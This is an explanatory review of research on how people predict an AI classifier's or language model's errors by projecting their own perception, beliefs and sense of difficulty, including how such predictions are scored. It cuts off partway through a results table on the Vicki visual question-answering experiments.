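# How people predict AI errors from their own perception and thinking

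## What predicting an AI error involves and how it is scored

In the simplest experiments on predicting AI errors, a person looks at a photograph and says whether a classifier will label it correctly. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of labels, such as "baseball" or "not baseball". The person cannot watch the classifier work and has little to go on except the picture, so many people consider what they see in it, or how hard they find it, and expect the classifier to do about as well as they would. Researchers have studied how reliable this approach is, at first mostly with image classifiers and more recently with language models such as ChatGPT.

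Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, gave 149 people the baseball version of the task. Each participant saw 60 pictures in three blocks of 20. For each picture, they said whether it had to do with baseball, predicted whether the classifier would call it baseball, rated their confidence, and then saw the classifier's answer. Participants who had only the pictures to work from labelled about 98% of them correctly, but in the first block they correctly predicted the classifier's answer for an average of just 12 of the 20 pictures.

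### Mental models and the error boundary

People predict an AI system's errors using what psychologists call a mental model, a working picture of how a system behaves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) describes a mental model of an AI system as covering when the system performs well, when it fails and where it has quirks. Someone who has noticed that a classifier calls almost any grassy field "baseball" can predict some of its errors without knowing anything about neural networks. Knowing how a network works is of limited help. Glasgow and colleagues point out that even a network's designers can only infer how it will respond to a new image.

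The mental model has to capture the error boundary, the division between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define this boundary as a function. For a classifier *h* that returns an answer *h*(*x*) to an input *x*, the error boundary *f* takes the pair (*x*, *h*(*x*)) and returns "true" if the answer is right and "false" if it is wrong. The person's mental model *m* also returns "true" or "false", but it works from *x′*, the features of the input that the person can observe.

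The error boundary is different from the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one label from inputs that get another. If a hospital uses a classifier to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge, the decision boundary separates the patients it marks as likely to return from the rest, while the error boundary separates the patients it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. The two boundaries can be in quite different places. In a hypothetical case from Bansal and colleagues, the classifier is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and always right about everyone else. A doctor could quickly learn that rule and predict every error without knowing how the classifier reaches its answers.

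Real error boundaries are rarely so tidy, partly because *x* and *x′* differ. The doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed medication, even though the electronic record doesn't show this. The classifier may use trends in test results that the doctor has not looked at. Two patients who seem alike to the doctor can therefore differ in the classifier's input, and an error that follows strictly from that input will seem random to the doctor.

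Predicting an AI's errors matters when a person, such as a doctor, has to decide whether to accept or override its recommendation, as in the arrangement that Bansal and colleagues study. A faulty mental model of the AI leads people to accept wrong recommendations and override right ones. Even when a person correctly predicts an error, they may not know the right answer. If there are two possible labels, ruling out the AI's label leaves the right one, but if there are a hundred species of bird, many possible answers remain.

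### Two ways of using oneself as a guide

"What would I do?" is a natural question for a person with no record of the machine's behaviour, and people can use it in two ways.

One way to predict an AI's answer is belief projection, which means assuming that the AI will give the answer one would give oneself. The term comes from Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, who asked people to predict which of two labels an image classifier would choose. One picture showed a barn, and the options were "barn" and "flagpole". A person projecting their own belief would predict "barn", but the classifier chose "flagpole".

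People generally think their own answers are right. Someone who projects her beliefs onto the machine expects it to share her answer, so she also expects it to be right. She can suspect an error only on pictures where she has no firm answer of her own.

The other way is difficulty projection, which means predicting that the AI will fail on what people find hard and succeed on what they find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call it "Human Projection" and study it with mathematics problems and ChatGPT. They measure human difficulty as the share of people who get a task wrong. An ordinary user does not have that figure and presumably estimates it from her own effort or from what she knows of other people's mistakes. Unlike someone using belief projection, she can predict failure even when she is sure of the answer herself.

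Projecting belief and projecting difficulty can lead to opposite predictions for the same image. Yang and colleagues mention two breeds of dog, the Yorkshire terrier and the silky terrier, which people unfamiliar with dogs struggle to tell apart. A breeder might recognise a photograph of a silky terrier at once. If she projects her belief, she predicts that the classifier will correctly answer "silky terrier". If she projects difficulty, she predicts that the classifier will get it wrong, because most people would. With the barn, both methods wrongly predict success, since the picture is easy and she has the right answer. An experiment that used only pictures like the barn could not show which method its participants were using. Yang and colleagues conflate the two methods to some extent, since they also assume that people expect the machine to succeed wherever they themselves find the task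 easy.

One direct way to look for belief projection is to check whether people's predictions more closely resemble the AI's behaviour or human behaviour. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) makes this comparison for choices that the language model GPT-4o made on behalf of a user. It uses a scale on which 1 means that people's average prediction matched the model's average choice, and 0 means that it matched the human participants' average choice. The predictions were substantially closer to the human average. Because the scale compares averages, it cannot be used to distinguish participants who projected their own choices from those who were thinking of people in general.

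### Scoring the predictions

Counting how many such predictions come true can be a misleading way to score them, as a constructed example shows. Of 100 images, 20 are hard for people and 80 are easy. The machine gets 40% of the hard images wrong (8 errors) and 5% of the easy ones (4 errors), for a total of 12 errors. The table compares three ways of predicting the machine's performance.

| Prediction rule | Errors foreseen (of 12) | Correct answers wrongly predicted to fail (of 88) | Predictions that come true |
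|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is always correct | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| The machine fails on every hard image | 8 | 12 | 84% |
| The machine fails on 20 images picked at random (average result) | 2.4 | 17.6 | 72.8% |

The top row is the always-correct baseline, the score a person would get by predicting that the system is right every time. It equals the system's accuracy on the test images. This strategy requires no knowledge of the individual images and never warns of an error. The second row is the crudest form of difficulty projection. It predicts two thirds of the errors, far more than random guessing with the same number of warnings, but still scores four points below the baseline. The four errors it misses are all on easy images, where a person's own experience of the picture would give them no reason for doubt.

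The score is lower because predicting failure for a whole group of images gains a point for each image the machine gets wrong and loses a point for each one it gets right. The total rises only if the machine errs on more than half of the group. On the hard images it errs on 40%, so the rule gains 8 points and loses 12. A better machine has fewer groups on which it fails more than half the time, so it is harder to beat the baseline using accurate knowledge of its weaknesses.

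Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a prediction is useful, so scoring also uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of the AI's errors that the person predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct answers that the person predicted would be errors. The difficulty rule has a hit rate of 8 in 12, or 67%, and a false-alarm rate of 12 in 88, or about 14%. Both rates are 20% for random warnings and zero for the always-correct baseline. A hit rate above the false-alarm rate indicates at least some ability to tell the AI's errors from its correct answers.

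Scores from real experiments also need to be compared with the baseline of always predicting that the classifier is correct. Glasgow and colleagues chose their pictures so that the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 in each block, which set this baseline at 70%. Participants who saw only the pictures averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 correct predictions in the three blocks, below the baseline each time. These averages do not show whether participants had learned anything about the classifier, because people who catch some errors but raise many false alarms can also score below the baseline. The baseline would have been above 90% on the full collection of pictures, where the classifier was right more often than in the selected set.

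Yang and colleagues went much further and used twice as many errors as correct answers. Always predicting "correct" would score 33% on such a test. An ideal belief projector, who labels every image perfectly and assumes the classifier does too, would also score 33%, because she would foresee all of its correct answers and none of its errors. Without explanations to help them, participants foresaw 85% of the classifier's correct answers and 33% of its errors, for an overall score of 49.8%. Random guessing between two labels would give about the same overall score, but it would predict 50% of the correct answers and 50% of the errors. Participants scored this low because they strongly expected the classifier to be right, and most of the test items were errors.

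A high hit rate can mislead if the false-alarm rate is also high. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on topics from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the AI's advice contradicted a person's own judgement, people kept their judgement in 80% of cases where the advice was wrong, but also in 66% of cases where it was right. If each rejection is counted as a prediction of error, these figures are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. This reading is loose, since people may keep their first answer without forming any view of the AI. Berger and colleagues interpret the pattern with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how ready they are to give one response over the other. They conclude that people discriminated too poorly between good and bad advice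 and also relied on advice too little overall.

The number of false alarms worth tolerating for each hit depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In the game used in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, a person earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for overriding the machine. A person who accepts all 100 answers in the constructed example earns 88 × 4 − 12 × 16 = 160 cents. A person who follows the difficulty rule, overriding the machine on the 20 hard images and accepting the other 80 answers, earns 76 × 4 − 4 × 16 = 240 cents. That is 50% more, even though the difficulty rule predicts less accurately. Overriding pays in this game wherever the machine errs more than 20% of the time, whereas counting correct predictions puts the threshold at 50%. If accepting a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, a person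 would earn more by accepting everything (304 cents) than by following the difficulty rule (288 cents).

### Three views of the habit

Researchers hold roughly three views on how people should predict a machine's errors. Bos and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "effective anthropomorphism" for the view that people make good initial predictions by expecting a classifier to perceive as people do. In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) calls the expectation that an AI system perceives and thinks as people do "cognitive anthropomorphism", and holds that it is widespread and often wrong. The third view, which draws on the work of Bansal and colleagues, is that people should learn the machine's error boundary from experience with its successes and failures, instead of inferring it from how they themselves perceive and think.

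## The view that a person's own perception is a good first guide

The main evidence for this view comes from *Mental models of AI-based systems*, the 2019 study in which Bos and colleagues introduced effective anthropomorphism. Participants looked at pictures from three classes and predicted whether an image classifier would label each one correctly. At the start, 69% of their predictions were right, which Bos and colleagues considered much better than chance. After 137 trials with feedback, 73% were right, a small but statistically significant gain.

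Participants also commented on their predictions. Glasgow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2019 study, later wrote that people tended to credit the classifier with "aspects of their understanding of their own visual and perceptual processes". In the later baseball experiment, for example, some participants mentioned that a picture was blurry, and others justified their predictions about the classifier by writing that the picture was "clearly baseball", which describes how it looks to a person.

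Mueller criticises the habit of predicting AI errors from one's own perception, but fairly summarises Bos and colleagues as claiming that it can be "an effective way to frame an initial mental model". This claim concerns only the starting point and leaves open how useful the assumption is after that. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, which tested people on pictures designed to fool classifiers, goes further and calls human intuition "a more reliable guide to machine (mis) classification than has typically been imagined".

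### How good a start 69% is

Whether 69% is a good score depends on how often the classifier was right, because always predicting that it was right would earn a score equal to its accuracy. The abstract of the 2019 study does not give that accuracy, so readers cannot compare the two scores.

An average score of 69% shows some ability to tell the classifier's errors from its correct answers only if the classifier was right on between 31% and 69% of the pictures. Suppose the classifier is right on a share *a* of the pictures, and a person without this ability predicts an error on a share *q* of them, chosen at random. Her expected score is *a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*, which falls between *a* and 1 − *a* for any *q*. If the classifier was right on half the pictures, she would score 50% on average, and 69% would be clear evidence of skill. If it was right on 90%, she could average 69% by predicting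 errors on about 26% of the pictures at random.

The same problem affects the improvement to 73%. With a classifier that is right 90% of the time, a person who gives warnings at random could go from 69% to 73% just by warning about 21% of the pictures instead of 26%. She would have learned that the classifier is usually right, but nothing about which pictures it gets wrong. Participants may well have learned more than this, but we would need their hit and false-alarm rates to tell.

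The study also cannot show that projection produced the initial score. The comments suggest that participants projected, but testing this would require a comparison group that predicted in some other way. Comments are also an imperfect record of how someone reached a prediction, since people can guess quickly and find a reason afterwards.

Bos and colleagues used one classifier and one kind of task, so their result may not apply to other systems. If a classifier made most of its errors on pictures that look easy to people, participants' own perception would be a much worse first guide. People may also do worse when there is no picture to look at, as when they predicted GPT-4o's choices in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*.

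### Why people and classifiers might struggle with the same pictures

If the same things made pictures hard for people and for classifiers, that would help explain why a person's own perception could be a good first guide to a classifier's errors. The explanation below is reconstructed from other research and should not be attributed to Bos and colleagues.

One shared cause is that people supply the labels. They choose the categories and decide which pictures belong in each, and training adjusts the network until its answers mostly match theirs. Mueller likewise argues that any resemblance between a classifier's categories and human ones is "as likely as not smuggled in" through the training data. He means this as a warning, since one could just as easily train a network on categories no person would use. But for a classifier trained on ordinary human labels, it is also a reason to expect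 projection to work fairly well.

People also influence which pictures a network learns from. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to train many classifiers, including part of the one in the baseball experiment. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that a picture got into the collection only if a large share of the annotators who checked its label agreed that it fitted. This share is the picture's selection frequency. A network trained on ImageNet has had little practice with pictures that people find hard to recognise, so it would be reasonable to expect it to do worse on them.

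*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives some support to this view. It describes several new test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet. One consisted of the ten pictures in each class with the highest selection frequency, which is the share of annotators who judged that a picture belonged to its class. Classifiers were about 2% more accurate on this set than on the original test set. But annotator agreement does not fully explain accuracy, which varied widely between the new sets even though all of them had an average selection frequency above 0.7.

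Human labels also determine what counts as an error. In one analysis in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, annotators chose some other label at least half as often as the official one for more than 70% of the pictures. A classifier that gives the other label is marked wrong, although many people would accept its answer. Someone who notices that two labels fit a picture therefore has good reason to think the classifier may get it wrong, even if she knows nothing about the network.

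This does not work for every picture. A photograph of several objects can have a high selection frequency, because everyone agrees the labelled object is in it, and still be hard for a network to learn from. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, was generally more accurate on classes with higher selection frequency, but there were exceptions.

Poor image quality is another cause of errors that people and classifiers share. Blur removes detail that both could have used, and a partly hidden object gives both less information. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, lists poor lighting, motion blur, small distant objects, camouflage and unusual viewpoints among the other conditions that cause problems for image-recognition systems. People can also see when most of these conditions are making a picture difficult.

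The same blur can affect people and neural networks very differently. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), people were more accurate than neural networks on pictures with added blur or noise. A person who can still make out a dog in a blurred photograph is warned that a network might fail only if she considers how much effort it took her. The fact that blur makes recognition harder for both is therefore a better reason to expect a network to have difficulty where she does than to expect it to see what she sees.

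Medical evidence suggests that experts and neural networks can find the same images hard. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of neural network to diagnose skin conditions from magnified photographs. All five networks got the same 823 images wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared between zero and three. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then examined 190 of these images and 80 that every network had got right. Their diagnoses were correct 66.2% of the time on the images the networks had got right and 29.6% on the others.

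Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main explanation for this gap, although they could produce one by making doctors and networks seem to fail together on images they had diagnosed correctly. Cino and colleagues traced the source of the label for 254 of the hard images, and laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels. The mix of diagnoses differed between the two groups of images, but the gap also appears among melanomas alone. The doctors' majority verdict identified nine of the ten melanomas that the networks had got right, but only 31 of the 58 among the hard images.

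It is less clear why these images were hard. Cino and colleagues call image quality "a primary driver" of the failures in their abstract, but write in their conclusion that it explains them only partly. The more cautious claim seems right. Blurred or partly obscured images were more common in the hard group, but the researchers left out the hard images that the doctors had flagged as poor before comparing the doctors' accuracy, and still found a large gap. Some skin conditions may look too much alike in a photograph.

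These figures also give a rough idea of how well projection could work. Predicting that the networks would fail wherever a dermatologist's diagnosis was wrong would catch about 70% of the failures in this set, but it would also wrongly predict failure on about 34% of the images that the networks got right. In practice, projection would do worse, because doctors often don't know when they are wrong. They could, however, notice when colleagues disagree with them, which happened more often on the hard images. The test also left out images on which only some of the networks failed, where doctors and networks may have less in common.

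Disagreement between experts also helped predict a classifier's errors in another medical setting. *Difficulty Translation in Histopathology Images* (2020) found that a classifier's confidence correlated strongly with agreement among the annotators who had labelled the tissue images. One classifier in the study scored 91.9% on images with high agreement and 66.6% on images with low agreement, on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. Some of that difference may come from the labels, which are less certain when one annotator in three disagrees.

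Unusual examples might be harder for both people and classifiers. Mueller points out that human categories are graded, so that some dogs are more typical than others, and that classifiers pick up some of this structure from their training data. But when objects are in unusual poses, how much people struggle depends heavily on how long they look. According to *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), such poses cause errors in neural networks, while people with unlimited time recognised 98.9% of rotated objects, taking about two seconds on average. People made many more errors when they saw a rotated object for only 40 milliseconds, and even then their errors followed a different pattern from the networks'. Someone with unlimited time will easily recognise an upside-down chair, so she would have to imagine seeing it only for a moment before she suspected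 that a network might get it wrong.

### What a newcomer can learn, and whether projection is a bias

Two thirds of the participants in the baseball experiment had no previous experience with image classifiers. A further argument for projection is that, before any feedback, such newcomers have only their own experience of a picture to help them predict whether the classifier will get it wrong. People do seem to use that experience. Yang and colleagues found that their participants more often expected the classifier to be right on pictures they themselves found easy.

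Over 137 trials with feedback, newcomers' accuracy rose by only four percentage points, which is surprisingly little. Glasgow and colleagues described this 2019 result as people not having learned to predict the classifier's performance, which is a little harsh because the gain was statistically significant. They attribute the difficulty partly to neural networks being very complex and lacking human-like knowledge of the world, which makes it hard to tell how they reach an answer. They also say that the 60 pictures in their own experiment gave participants little chance to test many ideas about what the classifier was using. That explanation is less convincing for the 2019 study, which had more than twice as many trials.

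Even 137 trials may include few errors to learn from. If the classifier was right 90% of the time, participants saw about 14 errors, or fewer than five in each of the three classes. But Mueller cites research in which people learned abstract categories from only three to nine examples, with ten to twenty exposures. One possible explanation for the slow progress is that the classifier's errors did not form a category that people could see. If some errors depended on details of the input that people do not notice, participants may have predicted much of what was predictable by projection from the start, leaving little for feedback to add. This explanation is also a reconstruction, and the published scores are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

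A newcomer predicting whether a classifier will get her first picture right has only the photograph and her own reaction to it. Using that reaction is sensible if the same things tend to make pictures hard for both her and the classifier. Some would call this projection a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic error in judgement. The name "effective anthropomorphism" suggests judging the habit by how well it predicts. A fuller defence would be that a bias is a failure to make good use of the information one has, so projection is not a bias when people and the classifier find similar pictures hard.

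This defence applies to eyesight, but people can also project what they care about onto an AI. In Müller's experiments, participants watched a simulated AI highlight people near railway tracks and rated how well it had done. An instruction video had told them that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. Even so, the position of the people relative to the tracks affected the ratings more than anything else Müller varied. The participants were not predicting errors, but someone who projected the same concern when doing so might expect the AI to be especially good at spotting a person lying on the tracks, which nothing about blur or human labels would justify.

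The defence also gets weaker with time. A person who has seen the classifier's answers to a hundred pictures has information she lacked at the start, and she is ignoring some of it if she still relies only on her own eyes.

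## The view that expecting machines to be like people misleads

Users often find the mistakes of image classifiers strange. Mueller takes this as a sign that users had expected the classifier to work like a human mind. Nass and colleagues had already argued that people treat computers socially, much as they treat other people, and Mueller extends this idea from social behaviour to thinking.

He has better evidence that cognitive anthropomorphism is often wrong than that it is common. To show where it fails, he compares decades of research on how people sort things into categories with the behaviour of classifiers that he and his colleagues tested, including systems from Google, IBM and Amazon. His evidence that the habit is common is mostly that users are surprised by classifiers' errors, but someone who just expected the classifier to be reliable would be surprised too.

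### Where human and machine classification differ

People usually name things at a middle level of detail, which psychologists call the basic level. They say "pliers" rather than "tool" or "needle-nose pliers". Many of the classifiers Mueller discusses had to choose from the 1,000 labels of the ImageNet competition, which included more than 100 kinds of dog but no plain "dog". Such a classifier had to name a breed even when it had never learned the right one. A person who was unsure of the breed would say "dog", so someone who expects human-like answers will take "Chesapeake Bay retriever" as a sign that the classifier recognised the breed, and will predict that the answer is correct even when the classifier has no label for that breed.

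Adding broader labels did not solve the problem. In Mueller's tests, classifiers with labels at several levels often called a noisy picture of a hammer "product" or "metal". He reports that answers at the wrong level were a major source of error in the work his laboratory presented in 2019.

People can also wrongly predict how blur affects a classifier. They see a thing's overall shape before its details, so they can often tell that a blurred figure is a person but not the person's age or sex. Someone who expects a classifier to work this way will predict that it loses such fine distinctions first and still correctly labels the figure "person". According to Mueller, however, blur often severely impairs the classifier's performance.

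People also cope well when something hides part of an object. They infer the missing part, and even what lies beyond the edge of the picture, so a user would expect a machine to recognize a chair with its legs out of sight. Mueller expects classifiers that do not work out an object's three-dimensional shape to have trouble with many of the changes that people can ignore, though this is an inference rather than a test result.

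Mueller writes that turning an object or moving it to a place where it doesn't belong also affects classifiers, though people can generally still recognise it. Adobe Research's *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles* describes how researchers used 3D models to show vehicles at odd angles to Google's Inception v3 network, which labelled them as a bobsled, a punching bag and a parachute. Anyone who recognised the vehicles and expected the network to do the same would have been wrong. The researchers made these images to challenge the network, so the examples do not show how often an ordinary user would meet such errors. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects* (2022) reports that unusual poses reduced accuracy by an average of 29.5% across 38 networks.

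People and networks also learn differently. People can learn a new category from a handful of examples and recognise thousands of pictures after seeing each one once. So they might expect a classifier to recognise a new product after a few photographs, or to correctly label any picture in its training data. Mueller points out that networks need many examples and can misclassify even an image they were trained on.

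### What newer vision systems have changed

The dog breed example depends on a fixed list of labels, and it describes the classifiers of 2020 better than current systems. With CLIP, a model that links images to text, users can write the candidate labels themselves and include "dog". They can also try a category invented on the spot, such as "things to take on a camping trip", Mueller's example of something people can do but the classifiers of his time could not. Chatbots that accept images can also answer "a dog". But a chatbot that confidently named the wrong breed would mislead its user in the same way as the older classifiers.

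Users of these systems also often need to supply fewer examples. Networks still learn from very large numbers of pictures, but a model like CLIP can often apply a label its developers never specifically trained it to use. A user who expects it to handle a new category without hundreds of examples is less likely to be wrong than in 2020.

With blur, hidden parts and unusual poses, the gap between people and machines is more a matter of degree. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects* found that networks trained on very large datasets coped much better with unusual poses. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) describes research in which larger models improved considerably on simple images but less on difficult ones, while the CLIP models moved towards more human-like recognition. These findings suggest that the gap has been narrowing, but they predate the vision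 systems in use in 2026, so they don't show how large it is now.

### What people expected of classifiers

Mueller's 2020 article did not test users' expectations, but his laboratory studied them in other work. Linja, Alam and Mueller presented a paper on human predictions of classification errors at a conference in 2019. Linja's 2020 poster, *What the AI Saw*, described classifiers as "easily fooled by image distortions that don't impact human recognition". Its abstract gives no figures.

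Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) later ran a larger test, reported in *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*. They showed people and six popular classifiers pictures from ten categories of tools, altered in 17 ways. None of the alterations substantially impaired human recognition, and the few mistakes people made were mostly confusions about what a tool was for. Almost all the alterations worsened nearly every classifier's performance, often catastrophically. People's predictions of how well the classifiers would do were closer to the pattern of human errors than to the classifiers' actual performance.

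This result is the most direct support for the claim that people expect human-like errors from classifiers, but it does not distinguish cognitive anthropomorphism from optimism about technology. People had little trouble with any of the alterations, so someone who thought the classifiers would be right about everything would also have made predictions closer to human performance than to the machines'. A better test would include pictures that people find hard but classifiers label correctly. An optimist would predict success on those pictures, while someone who expected human-like errors would predict failure.

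### Projection onto a language model's choices

People also expect human-like behaviour in tasks without pictures. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia recruited 300 people in the United States in January 2025. Each participant made choices in nine problems, with small amounts of real money at stake, and then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average when acting for a human user. A prediction within 10% of the language model GPT-4o's average choice earned a 10-cent bonus.

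The problems covered risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In one, participants decided how many of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling them. In others, they decided how many tokens to give to a stranger, or how large a payment had to be for them to wait 60 days for it instead of taking a smaller one after 30. They also played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, and a game won by whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess.

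The researchers measured what they call anthropomorphic projection on the scale from 0 (the human average) to 1 (the AI's average). They calculated each score from the average prediction *P*, the average human choice *X* and the AI's average choice *Y*:

1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|)

When participants had 100 tokens to share, they gave away 27.3 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 31.7. GPT-4o actually gave 48.9. The prediction was 4.4 tokens from the human average and 17.3 from GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 0.20. The table shows this problem and four of the others.

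| Problem | Human average | Average prediction | GPT-4o's average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| The same, when the recipient gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 |
| Tokens bet out of 100 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57.3% | 51.2% | 10.1% | 0.13 |
| Number chosen when guessing two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

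Scores on all nine problems fell between 0.08 and 0.20. Even these low scores can overstate how well participants did, because the formula uses distances and ignores direction. In the betting problem, participants scored 0.15 even though they expected GPT-4o to bet more than people did and it bet far less.

The researchers also checked whether individuals' predictions followed their own choices, which averages can't show, and found that they did in every problem. In the 100-token sharing problem, for example, a participant who gave 10 tokens more than another predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more. Participants also predicted how GPT-4o would share 200 tokens, a problem they had not faced themselves. Those who had been more generous in the other sharing problems expected GPT-4o to be more generous in this one, so they were not just repeating a remembered answer.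 People with more experience of AI did not predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately.

In September 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the choices of other people instead of an AI. They projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had, but their average predictions were much more accurate. They expected others to give away 23.9 of 100 tokens, and the actual figure was 20.1. The two groups differed somewhat in age and background, so He, Shorrer and Xia do not put much weight on the difference in accuracy. Still, the result fits Mueller's view well, because the same habit led to good predictions about people and poor ones about a machine that behaved differently.

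Participants predicted GPT-4o's choices, not its errors. There is no correct number of tokens to give away, so a participant who misjudged GPT-4o's generosity had not overlooked a mistake. The experiment shows that people can expect an AI to resemble them when it doesn't. That expectation could lead them to miss errors on other tasks, but the experiment did not test this. The results also don't prove that participants thought the AI had a human-like mind. As He, Shorrer and Xia acknowledge, people who have little idea what an AI will do may fall back on an easy default.

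Newer models may also make choices closer to what people expect. The researchers think individual projection is likely to last longer, because people with different preferences will still tend to predict different answers from the same model, and those predictions can't all be right.

Misjudging an AI's choices can hurt someone who lets it decide for her. He, Shorrer and Xia show this with a mathematical model in which the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the person's ideal choice. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that a user loses 1 on average if she sticks to a default choice, and that she perceives only a fifth of the AI's bias. If the AI is always off by 5.1, she thinks it is off by 1.02, expects a loss of 1.04 and keeps her default. If developers improve it so that it is off by 4.9, she thinks it is off by 0.98 and expects a loss of 0.96. Unless she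 can study the decision herself at a smaller loss, she now hands it over to the AI and loses 24, so the improvement leaves her worse off.

### Changing the machine, the user or the interaction

Mueller worries about the opposite outcome, that people will reject a useful system because it does not behave as they expected. He suggests designers can reduce the mismatch by changing the AI, the user or the interaction between them.

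Developers could change the AI so that it succeeds and fails more as people do. Princeton University's *To See Like a Human* describes a project that collected 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 images and trained classifiers on how uncertain people were about each image, instead of on a single correct label. The classifiers learned to label images more as people do. Mueller cautions against taking imitation too far, since people use AI because it does some things better than they can, and he sees little point in giving it human forgetfulness or biases. He prefers changes that bring a system closer to users' expectations without making it less capable, such as better use of an object's shape. Another option is to add altered pictures to the training data, which improved the classifiers in the tool experiment, though they still made errors.

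Changing the user means teaching her where the system fails. Mueller gives the example of a phone app that finds products from photographs. Its makers could tell people to photograph the product in bright light, in a standard position, against a plain background. A user who follows this advice avoids many errors without having to predict them. When users can't choose the picture, he recommends training them with examples of both the system's successes and its failures. Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, developed this kind of training for a program that reads handwritten digits. One of her rules was that the program often mistakes a 4 with a closed top for a 9.

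The way users interact with an AI can change even if the AI and their training stay the same. Some software highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier's answer. Mueller doubts that such displays are generally enough by themselves. He sees more promise in tools that let users compare pictures and answers and test their own ideas about what the classifier is doing.

### Whether a faulty guide is better than none

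Mueller's contrasts show where expecting a classifier to act like a person misleads users, but not how often users meet those cases. Someone who photographs ordinary objects, upright and in good light, may rarely meet them. If she knows nothing else about the classifier, an expectation that fails on blurred or rotated photos could still be better than none, at least as the starting point that Bos and colleagues had in mind.

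Linja's experiments with handwritten digits give this reply some support. In three of them, participants predicted the program's answers for one pair of digits without any training on that pair. The program was wrong on half of the test items, so predictions made without skill would have scored 50% on average. Participants scored 65%, 73% and 74%, so they evidently saw something in the digits that helped them tell errors from correct answers.

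These scores are limited evidence for two reasons. Many participants were not complete newcomers, because they had already practised on other digits in the same session. Linja had also chosen test items to fit rules that a person could see and put into words, and the two higher scores came after she removed ambiguous items. A 4 with a closed top looks rather like a 9 to people too, and people should be best at predicting errors of this kind from their own perception.

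The altered tools are close to the opposite case, since people recognised them easily and the classifiers often did not. A person going by her own perception would have predicted success on nearly all of them, and so scored about the same as a baseline that always predicts the classifier will be correct. Relying on her perception could still do harm by making her overconfident. Someone who thinks a classifier sees as she does has less reason to test it on a few rotated pictures before relying on it than someone who knows she has no idea how it sees.

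She could still judge how hard most pictures are for the classifier by how hard they are for her, and make exceptions for blurred pictures, odd angles and unexpected backgrounds. But she would have to learn those exceptions by seeing where the classifier succeeds and fails, because the pictures look easy to her.

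## The view that people should learn the machine's own pattern of errors

Someone who watches where a machine succeeds and fails can learn about errors that she would never predict from her own perception. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) made an early case for this kind of learning in *It Takes Two to Tango*. They argued that people who work with an AI need a "theory of AI's mind", meaning a sense of its strengths, weaknesses and quirks. They did not expect users to understand its internal workings. The phrase adapts "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and knowledge to others and to recognise that these may differ from one's own.

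They warned, as Mueller later did, that an AI often behaves quite differently from a person. Despite the name, they were not proposing that people treat an AI as human.

### Learning to predict Vicki

Their experiments used a program they called Vicki, which answers typed questions about photographs by picking from a fixed list of 1,000 answers. It scored 62.2% on a standard test where people scored 83.3%. Many of its errors follow a pattern. If someone asks about the colour of a small object, Vicki may name the main colour in the picture. It often answers "2" to questions that begin with "How many". It also has no way to reject a question, so if someone asks the colour of a woman's shirt, it will name a colour even if there is no woman in the picture.

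The researchers first asked 88 newcomers to predict whether Vicki would be right about 1,000 pairs of questions and pictures. The predictions were correct 59.9% of the time, slightly below the 61.5% they would have reached by always predicting success. Participants were too optimistic, predicting success on 75.5% of the pairs. The published figures imply that they predicted failure for about 30% of Vicki's errors and about 21% of its correct answers, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart.

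In the main experiment, each participant saw one question, such as "What room is this?" or "Is it raining?", with 100 different pictures. Some participants predicted whether Vicki would be right. Others predicted its exact answer, often for pictures that had nothing to do with the question. Half the participants got immediate feedback on the first 50 pictures. The researchers scored participants on the last 50, for which nobody got feedback. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reported the same results and some further tests.

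| | Predicting whether Vicki is right | Predicting Vicki's exact answer |
|---|---|---|
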